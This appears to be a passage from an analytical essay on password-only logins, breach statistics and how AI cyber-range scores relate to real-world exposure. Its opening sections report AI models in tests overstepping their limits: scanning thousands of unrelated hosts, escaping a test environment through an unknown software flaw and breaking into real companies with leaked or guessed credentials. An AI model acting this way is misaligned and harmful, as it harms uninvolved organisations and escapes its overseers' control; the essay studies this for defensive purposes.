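When its target shut down, the internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and eventually broke into one company's internet-facing application. According to the September account, the model searched the network addresses around its original target and treated the machines it found there as belonging to other contestants, although they belonged to unrelated organisations.

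According to Anthropic's timeline, the scan took no more than 28 of the run's roughly 1,300 actions, so it would have covered more than 300 targets per action. The model got in by moving on to another target, as did the criminal who attacked FortiGate firewalls earlier in the year. A test range with a single network does not allow this.

One company in 9,000 targets is a rate of about 0.011%. If each target independently has that chance of being open, an attacker who tries 9,000 of them has about a 63% chance of getting into at least one.

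The model may have been able to enter a much higher share of organisations than 1 in 9,000. Scanning an address only shows whether something answers there, and Anthropic does not say how many of the targets the model then tried to break into. Some addresses may have had nothing behind them, and one organisation may have owned several. The model also stopped once it recognised a real company, so it left many possible targets untested. According to Anthropic's September timeline, the model broke into several neighbouring machines and cloud accounts, which may not all have belonged to the same company.

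The figure may also be too high. Anthropic reported this scan because it led to a break-in, and other runs may have scanned thousands of addresses without getting into any. The scan also covered neighbouring addresses at one hosting provider, which are not a random sample of organisations. The figure is useful as an example of how an attacker can search, but not as an estimate of exposure.

### Organisations that noticed nothing

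On 27 July, Anthropic contacted the three organisations from its first search. It initially reached two of them, and neither had noticed the activity. The earliest of these break-ins was in April, so at least one may have gone undetected for about three months.

Opus 4.7's activity was not especially discreet. The model lost access when the company's server stopped responding, possibly because a defender had shut it out. But if the company was one of the two organisations that noticed nothing, the server must have stopped for another reason.

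According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the Australian government also missed an intrusion by an OpenAI agent, which got into files on a Medicare statistics portal in June. The government learned of it only when OpenAI notified it on 10 September.

Most cyber ranges have no active defenders, as critics point out, but nobody was responding to the intruder at these organisations either. These organisations may be unusual, because a company that noticed an attack early might have blocked it before the model got in.

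### The unknown flaw in the Hugging Face case

OpenAI's models had no open connection to the internet when they began the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with approved software. Claude did not need to exploit a flaw to get out because its connection to the internet was already open.

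The models were looking for answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them, so a company with weaker defences would not have served the same purpose. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they got in by using Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet, including 14 in a single public dataset, together with flaws in the company's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face traced the start of the intrusion to a malicious dataset that its systems processed.

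The models could discover new flaws, but they still relied partly on credentials that somebody had left in public. MFA might not have protected those credentials, since programs often use such credentials without going through a login page. Later in the attack, the models used stolen VPN credentials to connect an outside system to Hugging Face's VPN, which got them past network restrictions on access to its code. OpenAI does not say whether the VPN required a second factor from people, or whether the stolen credentials belonged to a person.

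Even if every staff login had required MFA, the models might still have got in through the flaws. This limits what any login defence can do against the most capable attackers. The breaches at Colonial and Change Healthcare do not show this limit, because a password was enough to get in.

Hugging Face also noticed the attack. The models were inside parts of its main systems from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were probably responsible. The attack left many traces, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

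### Meta's and Google's models

Meta's Muse Spark entered another company's systems during a test that Irregular had also connected to the internet by mistake. *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the model exploited a "security vulnerability in a third-party service", which could mean almost anything from a software flaw to a missing login. In August, Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective after its investigation.

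Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, again during Irregular's tests. At one company, which had the same name as a fictional target, the model guessed a password. In the other two cases, it searched the web, found other companies' credentials in public repositories and used them to get into those companies' systems, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google said the model stopped in all three cases.

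Of these incidents, Gemini's break-ins most resemble the breaches at Microsoft and Snowflake's customers, because they also relied on valid credentials. The guessed password apparently worked by itself, so that login probably had no second factor. The Wall Street Journal reported, in a passage quoted by Willison, that the model kept guessing until it got in, which suggests that no lockout stopped it. Google has not published the number of guesses or said whether any of the three companies Gemini broke into used MFA.

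These cases may also involve fewer companies than they seem to. Claude, Gemini and an OpenAI model each attacked a real organisation whose name matched, or nearly matched, that of a fictional target in one of Irregular's tests. The developers have not named the organisations. If all three models were given the same exercise, they may have broken into the same poorly protected company.

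## How often intrusions begin at a login without MFA

Famous breaches such as those at Colonial and Change Healthcare show how much damage can follow from a password-only login, but they are poor evidence of how often intrusions begin at one. They are well known because the attacks succeeded. When a thief tries a stolen password on a portal and gives up because it also requires a code, the attempt leaves no testimony or court papers.

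Firms that investigate break-ins also publish statistics on hundreds or thousands of ordinary cases. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* attributes 9% of intrusions to stolen credentials, while Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* reports that "identity weaknesses" played a material role in almost 90% of investigations. The firms count different things, and neither figure is the share of intrusions that began at a login without MFA.

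### Ways in and weaknesses

Some of the figures describe only the first step of an intrusion. Mandiant's stolen-credentials category covers passwords from infostealers, leaked databases and criminal forums, and does not separate logins with and without MFA. Its share fell from 16% in 2024 to 9% in 2025. Verizon, which pools cases from almost 100 contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers, reports credential abuse as the first step in 13% of breaches. This share also fell, but Security Point Break (2026) notes that some of the drop came from a change in method. Verizon now has a separate category for pretexting, in which an attacker wins the victim's trust with an invented story.

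Other figures count cases where investigators found a weakness in the victim's systems, whether or not the intruder got in through it. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports that MFA was "not enabled or not fully configured" in 59% of incidents. Cisco Talos (2026), the security arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, found "authentication abuse" in 65% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026. That category includes cases where attackers defeated MFA, so some of the victims had it.

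Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), from a cyber insurer's response firm, reports how intruders get in, but its figure covers only ransomware. Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names* (2026) gives Talos's third-quarter figure for weak authentication or MFA. Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives a broader count from Verizon's data.

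| Investigator | Cases | Clients or victims | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | About 412 in 2025 | Most often technology, finance and professional services | Stolen credentials as the way in, where known | 9% |
| Verizon | 19,905 breaches | Organisations in 145 countries | Credential abuse as the way in | 13% |
| Center for Internet Security, on Verizon's data | More than 22,000 breaches | The same | Credential abuse at any stage | 39% |
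| Help Net Security, on Talos's third quarter | – | Finance and public administration most often | Weak authentication or MFA | 33% |
| Beazley Security, third quarter | – | Ransomware victims | Stolen credentials as the way in, where known | 47% |
| Sophos | 661 | 84% with fewer than 1,000 employees | MFA missing or incomplete | 59% |
| Cisco Talos, second quarter | – | Healthcare, public administration and manufacturing most often | Authentication abuse, including defeated MFA | 65% |

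The total of 412 investigations is an inference, because Mandiant gives the size of its data only as more than 500,000 hours. The rounded percentages it publishes for its clients' industries and for how long intruders went unnoticed both fit a total of 412 exactly, though they would also fit a multiple of 412.

### Why the figures differ

An organisation without MFA may be breached by another route. *IR trends Q3 2026* (Johnson, 2026) describes espionage against telecoms companies, mostly by groups that Talos links to the Chinese state. Investigators found that the victims relied on passwords alone, with no evidence of MFA. But the intruders routinely got in with valid credentials and by exploiting a known flaw in management pages open to the internet. These victims would appear in a count of organisations without MFA, but a breakdown of how intruders got in might list them under software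 flaws.

Verizon's two figures differ for a similar reason. It found that credential abuse was the first step in 13% of breaches and occurred at some point in 39%, so in about two-thirds of the breaches that involved it, the attacker had already got in another way. MFA on the outer login would not have kept those attackers out, but MFA on internal systems might have slowed them.

Sophos attributed 42% of its cases to compromised credentials, while Mandiant attributed 9% to stolen ones. Both categories include cases where the earliest activity investigators can see is someone logging in with a valid password, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in who hires each firm. More than half of the organisations in Sophos' data have 250 employees or fewer, and such firms seldom have much money or staff for security.

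Poor records may inflate both categories. If a firewall keeps its logs for only a week, they won't show that an intruder exploited a software flaw a month ago, and the earliest surviving trace may be an ordinary login. Sophos acknowledges that in too many cases it could not tell how the attacker had obtained the credentials. Talos found insufficient logging in 42% of its second-quarter cases, and in several of them investigators could not determine how the attacker got in because of the gaps.

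The result also depends on the type of attack. In 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, attackers got in by guessing passwords (20%) or using stolen credentials (10%). Across all of Mandiant's cases, password guessing was too rare to have its own category. However, the ransomware percentages fit a sample of only 30 cases, so the 20% is probably six companies. With so few, chance alone could easily have produced anything from 10% to 37%.

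Quarterly figures can mislead even when the method stays the same. Beazley Security attributed 67% of its ransomware cases to stolen credentials in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, which looks like a sharp improvement. But the number of ransomware incidents reported to the firm rose by 38%. If the cases with a known way in grew at the same rate, then for every 100 cases in the second quarter there were 138 in the third:

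second quarter: 100 × 0.67 = 67 began with stolen credentials

third quarter: 138 × 0.47 ≈ 65 began with stolen credentials

On that assumption, break-ins with stolen credentials hardly fell. Attackers added other methods, especially exploiting software flaws, whose share doubled from 14% to 28%.

Talos's figures are harder to follow because the name of the category changed between quarters. They went from 35% in the first quarter to 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026) calls the first figure "MFA weaknesses", and the second is for authentication abuse. In the third quarter, Talos also listed problems with managing credentials separately, at another 33%. If Talos split one category in two and no case fell into both, the total would be 66%, close to the second quarter's 65%.

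The investigators agree more closely about software flaws. Attackers got in through exploits in 32% of Mandiant's cases, 31% of Verizon's and 33% of Talos's in the third quarter, though Sophos puts exploited vulnerabilities at only 16% of root causes. MFA on staff logins does little against most of these attacks. Beazley Security investigated an intrusion that AI agents carried out almost entirely by themselves. The agents tried several software flaws until one worked.

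### A range from Sophos' cases

Sophos publishes enough to work out roughly how many of its cases could have begun at a login without MFA. Its percentages translate into 278 cases of compromised credentials and 103 of password guessing, or 381 out of 661. MFA was missing or incomplete in 393. Since the two groups add up to more than 661, some cases must belong to both:

smallest overlap: 381 + 393 − 661 = 113 cases, or 17%

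largest overlap: 381 cases, or 58%

The range is wide, and the true figure could be below its lower end, because a company in both groups might have had MFA on the login that the intruder used and lacked it on another system. But the 381 leave out phishing, which caused another 6% of cases and sometimes gives an attacker a password that is enough to log in. Sophos releases a redacted version of its data, which might allow researchers to narrow the range.

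Sophos also sorts the organisations without working MFA into three groups, but does not give the size of each. Some wrongly believed they had turned it on. Others had misconfigured it, as Medibank admits it did with its VPN. The rest knew they lacked it and gave investigators reasons, including that managers were "uncomfortable" with the idea.

### The missing comparison

Suppose that 60% of breached organisations lacked MFA, roughly the share Sophos found. Whether that makes missing MFA a risk depends on how many organisations lack it in general. Imagine 10,000 organisations, of which 100 suffer a break-in during a year, 60 of them without MFA:

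| | If 20% of all organisations lack MFA | If 60% of all organisations lack MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations without MFA | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Broken into | 60 (3%) | 60 (1%) |
| Organisations with MFA | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Broken into | 40 (0.5%) | 40 (1%) |

If only 20% of all organisations lack MFA, those without it are six times as likely to suffer a break-in. If 60% lack it, the risk is the same with or without MFA, and the investigators' 60% shows no association at all. The same ratio comes from comparing odds. With *b* as the share lacking MFA among the breached and *p* as the share among all organisations,

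relative risk = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] ÷ [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]

For the first column this gives 1.5 ÷ 0.25 = 6, and for the second 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1.

An investigator's caseload cannot supply *p*, because it contains only organisations that had an incident. The nearest thing in these reports is the 23% of suppliers in Verizon's data that had fully fixed the gaps in their cloud MFA. That is a repair rate, and a supplier that had protected every account from the start would have had nothing to repair. Treating the other 77% as the general share without full MFA would imply that Sophos' breached clients were better protected than average:

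[0.595 ÷ 0.405] ÷ [0.77 ÷ 0.23] ≈ 0.4

This result is hard to believe, and it mostly shows that the repair rate is the wrong number to use for MFA coverage. A sound estimate of coverage would have to describe organisations like Sophos' clients, most of them small, and use the same test of whether MFA is complete. Without such an estimate, the 59% is compatible with a large effect or with none. For instance, if 40% of comparable organisations lacked full MFA, the relative risk would be about 2.2.

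Asking companies whether they use MFA would not settle the matter either, because many in Sophos' first two groups would have said yes, as Colonial could have. A survey would therefore tend to underestimate *p* and overstate the benefit of MFA. Testing the logins would be more reliable, but outsiders generally need an organisation's permission and a working account to do that.

Even an accurate ratio could overstate the effect of MFA, because some of the extra risk at companies without it would come from other weaknesses. These companies may also be slow to install updates and have nobody watching for alerts. Sophos found systems without the kind of protection it provides in 29% of cases, and reports that missing logs were the second most common problem after missing MFA.

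Individual cases are stronger evidence here than the statistics, which cover far more organisations but seldom show which missing defence let the intruder in. At Change Healthcare, for example, it is reasonably clear what a second factor would have changed.

### Intrusions that got past MFA

In a case that Sophos handled in 2025, an attacker got into a company several times even though it had MFA. Employees followed links in phishing emails, entered their passwords on a fake login page and approved the MFA prompts that followed. The company was slow to reset the stolen credentials. Nearly a week later, the attacker returned with a stolen session that was still valid, so no new prompt appeared. Sophos stopped the attack before it did much damage, but at least one wave had affected more than a fifth of the company's employees.

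Talos called similar methods the most common weakness in its cases from the second quarter of 2026. It lists fake login pages that relay the real one, stolen session tokens, repeated MFA prompts, older sign-in routes that skip MFA, and the enrollment of an attacker's own device as the second factor. Some of these also appeared in the first quarter, when one intruder avoided a company's MFA by connecting an email program directly to its mail server. Most of these methods work against a particular kind of MFA or depend on a gap in it, as in the June campaign against Microsoft accounts.

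Voice phishing, or deceiving people by phone, has become at least as common a way in as stolen credentials in Mandiant's data. It was the way in for 11% of Mandiant's cases in 2025, only a handful more cases than stolen credentials. The gap was wider in cloud break-ins, where voice phishing accounted for 23% and stolen credentials for 16%. One group that Mandiant tracks phoned company help desks, posed as employees and asked staff to reset passwords and change MFA settings. Another persuaded employees to hand over credentials and authorise a malicious application, which then had access to the company's data.

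In several cases from the third quarter of 2026, according to Johnson, callers pretended to be the company's help desk and talked employees into giving them remote control of a computer. The employees were already signed in, so a stronger login would have made little difference. One of these calls ended in ransomware. Johnson told Help Net Security that the callers seemed to know little beyond names and email addresses and were looking for anyone who would believe them, so extra protection for executives and administrators would have missed many of the people they reached.

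Intruders can also bypass MFA with tokens stolen from a supplier. In 2025, intruders broke into an online software provider, took authentication tokens belonging to many of its clients, and used them to enter the clients' systems and download code. A client could have lost data this way even if it required a hardware key from every employee.

These cases prove that MFA can fail, but a growing number of them would not prove that it is getting worse. Assume that it blocks 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and that coverage rises from 50% of organisations to 95%:

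| | 50% have MFA | 95% have MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins per 1,000 organisations attacked, with MFA | 50 | 95 |
| Break-ins per 1,000 organisations attacked, without MFA | 500 | 50 |
| Share of victims that had MFA | 9% | 66% |

Total break-ins fall from 550 to 145, but the number of victims with MFA that investigators see almost doubles, and their share of the caseload rises from a small minority to two-thirds. The 90% of break-ins that MFA is assumed to stop is an invented figure, and attackers who switch to deceiving people by phone would lower it over time.

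The type of MFA affects how many of these break-ins continue. Talos and CISA both recommend phishing-resistant methods, and Talos also wants help desks to verify employees before they enrol a new device. Beazley Security thinks three measures together would have prevented most of the identity-based attacks it handled in the third quarter: using passkeys (sign-in keys stored on a user's device), blocking a rarely needed sign-in route, and accepting only company-managed devices. Beazley Security sells security services, but these measures match the routes attackers used. None of them would have helped an employee who gave a caller control of a computer that was already signed in.

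## What the cases share and how test networks compare

The table compares seven breaches and campaigns that began at a password-only login.

| Case | Login | Source of the password | Why MFA was missing | Time to detection | Other defences missing | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Old VPN profile | Unknown, though it was in a leaked batch | The company had forgotten the profile | 8 days, from a ransom note | A full list of its own logins | Pipeline shut for five days, $4.4 million ransom |
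| Medibank, 2022 | Staff VPN | Allegedly malware on a contractor's employee's own computer | One wrong setting | Allegedly about 7 weeks | Allegedly a response to alerts, and limits on an administrator account | Data on 9.7 million people |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Account in a test tenant | Guessed | The tenant was probably older than the MFA rule | 6 to 7 weeks, from mailbox logs | Limits on an old application's permissions | Executives' emails, some source code |
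| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Citrix portal | Allegedly a Telegram post | Old server not yet upgraded after an acquisition | 9 days, when ransomware struck | Allegedly segmentation, monitoring and isolated backups | Data on 192.7 million people, national outage, $22 million ransom |
| Snowflake customers, 2024 | Cloud data accounts | Mostly infostealers | Optional, and customers had not required it | 39 days until Snowflake knew | Network allow lists, changes of old passwords | Data from more than 100 companies |
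| FortiGate firewalls, early 2026 | Management pages | Guessed from common passwords | Not known | Not known | Limits on who could reach the page | More than 600 devices entered |
| Microsoft accounts, June 2026 | Older sign-in route | Apparently old leaks | No MFA policy, or one with gaps | Not known | A block on the older route | 78 accounts at 64 organisations, no visible use |

These breaches are known for missing MFA, so the reasons it was missing are more informative than its absence. Colonial, Microsoft and Change Healthcare all used MFA or had a policy requiring it, and Medibank says it did too. In each case, the intruder got in through a login where MFA had not been applied. Most of the June 2026 victims whose settings Huntress examined also had an MFA policy.

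Late detection is also common among these cases. In the first five, nobody stopped the intruder before data was taken. Colonial, and apparently Change Healthcare, learned of the break-in only when the ransomware appeared. This pattern may partly exist because breaches caught early are less likely to become famous.

The source of the password varies much more. Intruders guessed it, took it from an infostealer's log or apparently found it in an old leak, and nobody knows how they got Colonial's. The distance from the login to the target also varies. Snowflake's customers kept their data directly behind the login, while Medibank's intruder allegedly had to get through several systems first. A longer stay does not mean greater harm. Midnight Blizzard spent more than six weeks in Microsoft's systems without interrupting the company's services, whereas Colonial and Change Healthcare had to shut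 down within nine days of the intrusion.

### Three further incidents

Advanced Computer Software supplies patient-record systems to Britain's National Health Service. On the evening of 2 August 2022 an intruder signed in to a Citrix service for one of its products, Staffplan, with only a username and password. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), a decision by the UK's data protection regulator, records that investigators never learned where the password came from. Five and a half hours later the intruder probably exploited Zerologon, a flaw Microsoft had patched two years earlier, to gain administrator powers. Ransomware followed 29 hours after the login. Advanced had built and tested MFA for these customers in 2021 but had not rolled it out, because it planned to replace the products and thought customers would object. Two other products, which held about 95% of the personal data in that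 environment, did have MFA, but the intruder still reached the whole environment, stole data on 79,404 people and left 658 customers without some of their software, in some cases for months. The regulator found that MFA would probably have kept the intruder out, and fined Advanced £3.07 million in a settlement.

PowerSchool sells software that schools use to keep student records. In December 2024 someone used a contractor's stolen credentials to enter its support portal, then used the same username and password to open schools' databases. Alberta OIPC's *Investigation into the PowerSchool Breach* (2025), by the Canadian province's privacy commissioner, infers that the portal had no MFA, because a username and password were enough to get in. PowerSchool told the commissioner only that such controls "varied across PowerSchool products and platforms", and did not explain how the password was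 stolen. The company discovered the attack on 28 December, nine days after it began, but an unknown person had been signing in with the same credentials since August. Investigators could not tell whether it was the same intruder. The breach affected more than 700,000 people in Alberta, and the commissioner cites news reports of at least 62 million students worldwide.

On 29 December 2025, saboteurs attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant with nearly half a million customers. Each farm had a FortiGate VPN that was open to the internet and accepted a password alone, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national incident response team. It is not certain that the saboteurs used a password to enter the farms, because they destroyed most of the logs when they reset the devices, and some of the devices had previously had flaws that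 let attackers run commands remotely. The evidence is better at the plant, where surviving logs show logins to several VPN accounts without a second factor. At the farms, the saboteurs used default passwords to damage control equipment, and grid operators lost contact with the sites, though generation continued. At the plant, endpoint detection software stopped a file-destroying program on more than 100 machines.

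These incidents fit the table in most respects. After using a password, the intruder usually needed a second weakness, such as an unpatched server, a login shared between two systems or a factory-default password. The large Polish plant is a partial exception on detection, since its software prevented much of the damage. But it had also recorded a likely credential theft months earlier, and someone still got in through the VPN in December.

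In Poland, an intruder also reached a smaller heat plant by a route that a check of the plant's own logins would have missed. The plant, which serves about 50,000 people, lost a steam turbine and its water treatment system on the same morning. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack back to a wind farm's VPN device. From there the intruder reached a mobile router, and through it a private mobile network run by the grid operator, where the heat plant had a controller with a default password. The intruder had also tried and failed to guess the login to the plant's own firewall. The plant's staff at first blamed contractors working on site.

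### From one network to many organisations

A short formula connects such break-ins with an AI's score on a test network. For an attacker who relies on password-only logins, the expected number of organisations breached is

N × e × c × s

- N is the number of organisations the attacker tries.
- e is the share of them with at least one password-only login.
- c is the chance that the attacker holds a working password for such a login, where there is one.
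- s is the chance of reaching the goal once inside.

Suppose an attacker tries 10,000 organisations, 5% of them have a password-only login, and the attacker has a working password for 2% of those. The attacker gets into

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 10 organisations

If s is 30%, as it was for Claude Mythos Preview in its first ten attempts at The Last Ones, the attacker reaches the goal in three of them. The other figures in this example are invented, and the 30% is imprecise, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

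Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters:

| Assumption changed | Organisations breached |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| The AI always succeeds once inside (s = 100%) | 10 |
| Defenders stop nine in ten of those attacks (s = 3%) | 0.3 |
| Nine in ten exposed organisations close their password-only logins (e = 0.5%) | 0.3 |
| The attacker has five times as many working passwords (c = 10%) | 15 |
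| The attacker tries ten times as many organisations (N = 100,000) | 30 |

A range that starts the AI inside the network measures only s. In this example, even a perfect score raises the number of victims only from three to ten, because the attacker has no way into the other 9,990. AI may also help attackers find logins and passwords, but such a range does not test that.

The measured s applies only to networks defended like the range. In tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the attacking AI captured between 41% and 100% of the flags or machines in undefended ranges, and between 0% and 55% in ranges with AI defenders. These figures are shares of a network captured, not chances of complete success, but they show how much a score can change when only the defence changes.

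The formula also leaves out every other way in. Misuse of valid accounts is one of four routes that together began 88% of incidents at large organisations, according to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's annual report, as quoted in ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. The others are phishing and attacks on public-facing applications and remote services. An organisation that has closed all its password-only logins adds nothing to this sum but can still be broken into.

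### Why 99% coverage can leave a gap

A company might reasonably think that e is close to zero for organisations like itself, because it has MFA almost everywhere. Suppose it has 50 logins that outsiders can reach, and each has a 99% chance of being covered, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is uncovered is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

To bring that down to 1%, the company would need about 99.98% coverage of each login.

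In practice gaps cluster. A newly acquired business may bring ten unprotected portals at once, and Advanced left a group of older products without MFA for a single reason. If the 50 logins come in five blocks of ten, and each block is either covered or not, the chance of at least one gap falls to

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If either all 50 are covered or none are, the chance of a gap is 1%. Average coverage is 99% in each case, but here far fewer organisations have a gap, and those that do have gaps in all 50.

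This may do little to reduce the number of break-ins. An organisation with 50 unprotected logins gives a thief 50 chances to hold a matching password, so c rises as e falls. The table is based on the assumption that thieves hold working passwords for a random 0.1% or 10% of logins.

| How the gaps fall | Organisations with a gap | Entered per 10,000 if thieves can open 0.1% of logins | Entered per 10,000 if they can open 10% |
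|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 39% | 5.0 | 488 |
| In blocks of ten | 4.9% | 5.0 | 321 |
| All 50 together | 1% | 4.9 | 99 |

When stolen passwords are scarce, clustering hardly matters, because the total number of unprotected logins is the same and a thief rarely has more than one password for any company. Clustering helps only when passwords are plentiful enough for a thief to have several for the same company.

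A company that neglects its logins may also neglect its updates and alarms, so s may be higher for the organisations an attacker can enter than for organisations in general. The Polish farms, for example, had password-only VPNs and default passwords on the equipment behind them. CERT Polska adds that the industry often reuses accounts and passwords across several sites. If these farms did so, one stolen password could have given access to many sites.

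Coverage figures can also measure the wrong thing. Advanced could have accurately said that MFA protected 95% of the personal data in its health systems. The thief stole data only from products outside that 95%, but the shutdown that followed also took the two products with MFA offline, and at least one hospital trust lost access to its main patient records for weeks.

### The objection that ranges are too easy

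A real intruder must find a login that needs only a password, and the password itself, but an AI that starts inside a test network needs neither. In the worked example, the attacker finds both at one organisation in a thousand. Multiplying that by the range's 30% success rate gives a 0.03% chance of breaching any given organisation, so using the 30% figure for a typical company would overstate the danger by a factor of 1,000.

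Real networks are also larger than most ranges, and people sometimes monitor them. The Last Ones has a route to the goal by design, but a real company's network may not have one.

The part of this objection about access is correct, within limits. Intruders can buy tested logins from brokers, which makes c larger than it would be for an attacker working alone. But c is still below 100%, and an intruder who wants to break into one particular company may find no logins for it on sale.

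The part about planted routes became much weaker in December 2026, when AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range that imitates a company doing sensitive research. Nobody planted a route through it, and it has stronger controls than The Last Ones, including single sign-on, a separate workstation for administrators and endpoint protection. The AI started with a network connection but no company credentials, and had to recover the stored hash of an administrator's password in the research section. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168.

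So s can be close to 100% even on a network whose builders tried to secure it. Three features of the test limit how widely that figure applies. A mistake in the range's router let the AI disguise its connections as internal ones and skip machines it was supposed to take over first. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation. And no human or AI was responding to the attack.

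Models had less success in other tests of defended systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks by the model on fully hardened targets, though Irregular may define "fully hardened" more strictly than AISI does. When the consultancy Booz Allen had several models attack a defended Windows network, only Claude Mythos gained full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*.

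A larger network takes attackers longer to search, and AIs on ranges already waste effort on machines that lead nowhere. But a larger network also contains more forgotten servers and unchecked settings for them to use. When AISI had several models examine its own cloud environment, they found a misconfiguration that nobody had planted and that took five linked steps to exploit. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

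Human or AI defenders are the best remaining reason to think that test ranges overstate what an attacker could do on a real network. GPT-6 Astra averaged only 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges, barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the National Cyber Security Centre, said that Zero Energy gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

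But an organisation has to act on what it detects. Medibank's software allegedly raised alerts for weeks without an effective response. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw a similar failure when they had a small AI model defend their commercial company network. It detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 had, but it failed to change the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

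The objection is therefore a good one for a company that has MFA on every login and people who respond to alarms, but it is much less reassuring for a company whose portal accepts a stolen password alone and whose alerts go unread.

### Where a range resembles a real company

The case for taking a range's result at face value is that a real intruder who logs in with only a password starts roughly where the AI starts in the test. The next steps were often no harder than in a range. Advanced's health systems probably still had a notorious flaw two years after a fix was available, and the Polish control equipment accepted factory passwords.

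Haigh thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. He also considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, though he gave no figure. His view deserves weight because his agency sees how a great many organisations run their systems.

The starting points differ somewhat, though. The AI in Zero Energy works from a Linux machine full of hacking tools, already connected to the network. At Change Healthcare, the intruder allegedly had to get from a support employee's virtual desktop to the server behind it. Advanced's intruder also had to break out of Citrix. A range that begins with a connected attack machine leaves out this step. For Snowflake's customers, such a range instead adds a step, because the thieves had no network to cross.

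Ranges and victims' networks also differ in their technology. Zero Energy runs entirely on the simulated company's own servers, with no cloud login service, which AISI calls unusual today. Midnight Blizzard's route from a test account to executives' email depended on permissions in Microsoft's cloud, so a model's success against Windows servers is only indirect evidence that it could find such a route.

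A bigger weakness is that the breaches cannot show how many organisations have networks that resemble a test range. Attacks that fail, whether at the login or after it, seldom become public. If intruders failed nine times in ten after logging in, the published cases might look much the same. These cases are good evidence that networks as weak as The Last Ones exist, including at large companies, but poor evidence of how common they are.

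### Exposure that one network cannot show

In the worked example each organisation has only a 0.03% chance of being breached, but if their chances are independent, the chance that the attacker breaches at least one of the 10,000 is

1 − 0.9997¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The same 30% score therefore greatly exaggerates the danger to a company picked at random and understates the chance that the attacker will find a victim somewhere. Running an AI inside each of the ten networks the attacker enters would cost about $1,700 at the price of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, so the attacker has little reason to choose among them.

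One breach can also harm many organisations. The formula counts Advanced as one victim, though 658 customers lost services. It would also count PowerSchool once, and it would leave out the smaller Polish heat plant if that plant had no password-only login of its own. A company with good MFA can still depend on a supplier or neighbour without it.

The number of attackers also matters, because more attackers make more attempts. Haigh expects models with downloadable weights to reach abilities like Astra's during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that such models trail the best by four to six months. Their users could remove the safeguards that a company like OpenAI applies to its own service.

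The formula does not account for limits on scale. As a campaign grows, defenders change passwords or get the attacker's servers disconnected, as Huntress did temporarily in June 2026, so the last thousand targets may yield less than the first thousand. Criminals also need time to extort each victim.

AISI's ranges were never meant to measure exposure, so it would also be unfair to criticize them for omitting it. But using the score to forecast break-ins without the other three numbers is a mistake.

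Researchers could measure e separately by testing every internet-facing login of a random sample of organisations, including those of subsidiaries and test systems. If 5% of 300 organisations had a password-only login, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. Finding all the logins would be difficult, since Colonial itself had lost track of its old VPN. Estimating c would be even harder, because it depends on which passwords criminals hold and changes whenever somebody publishes a new batch.
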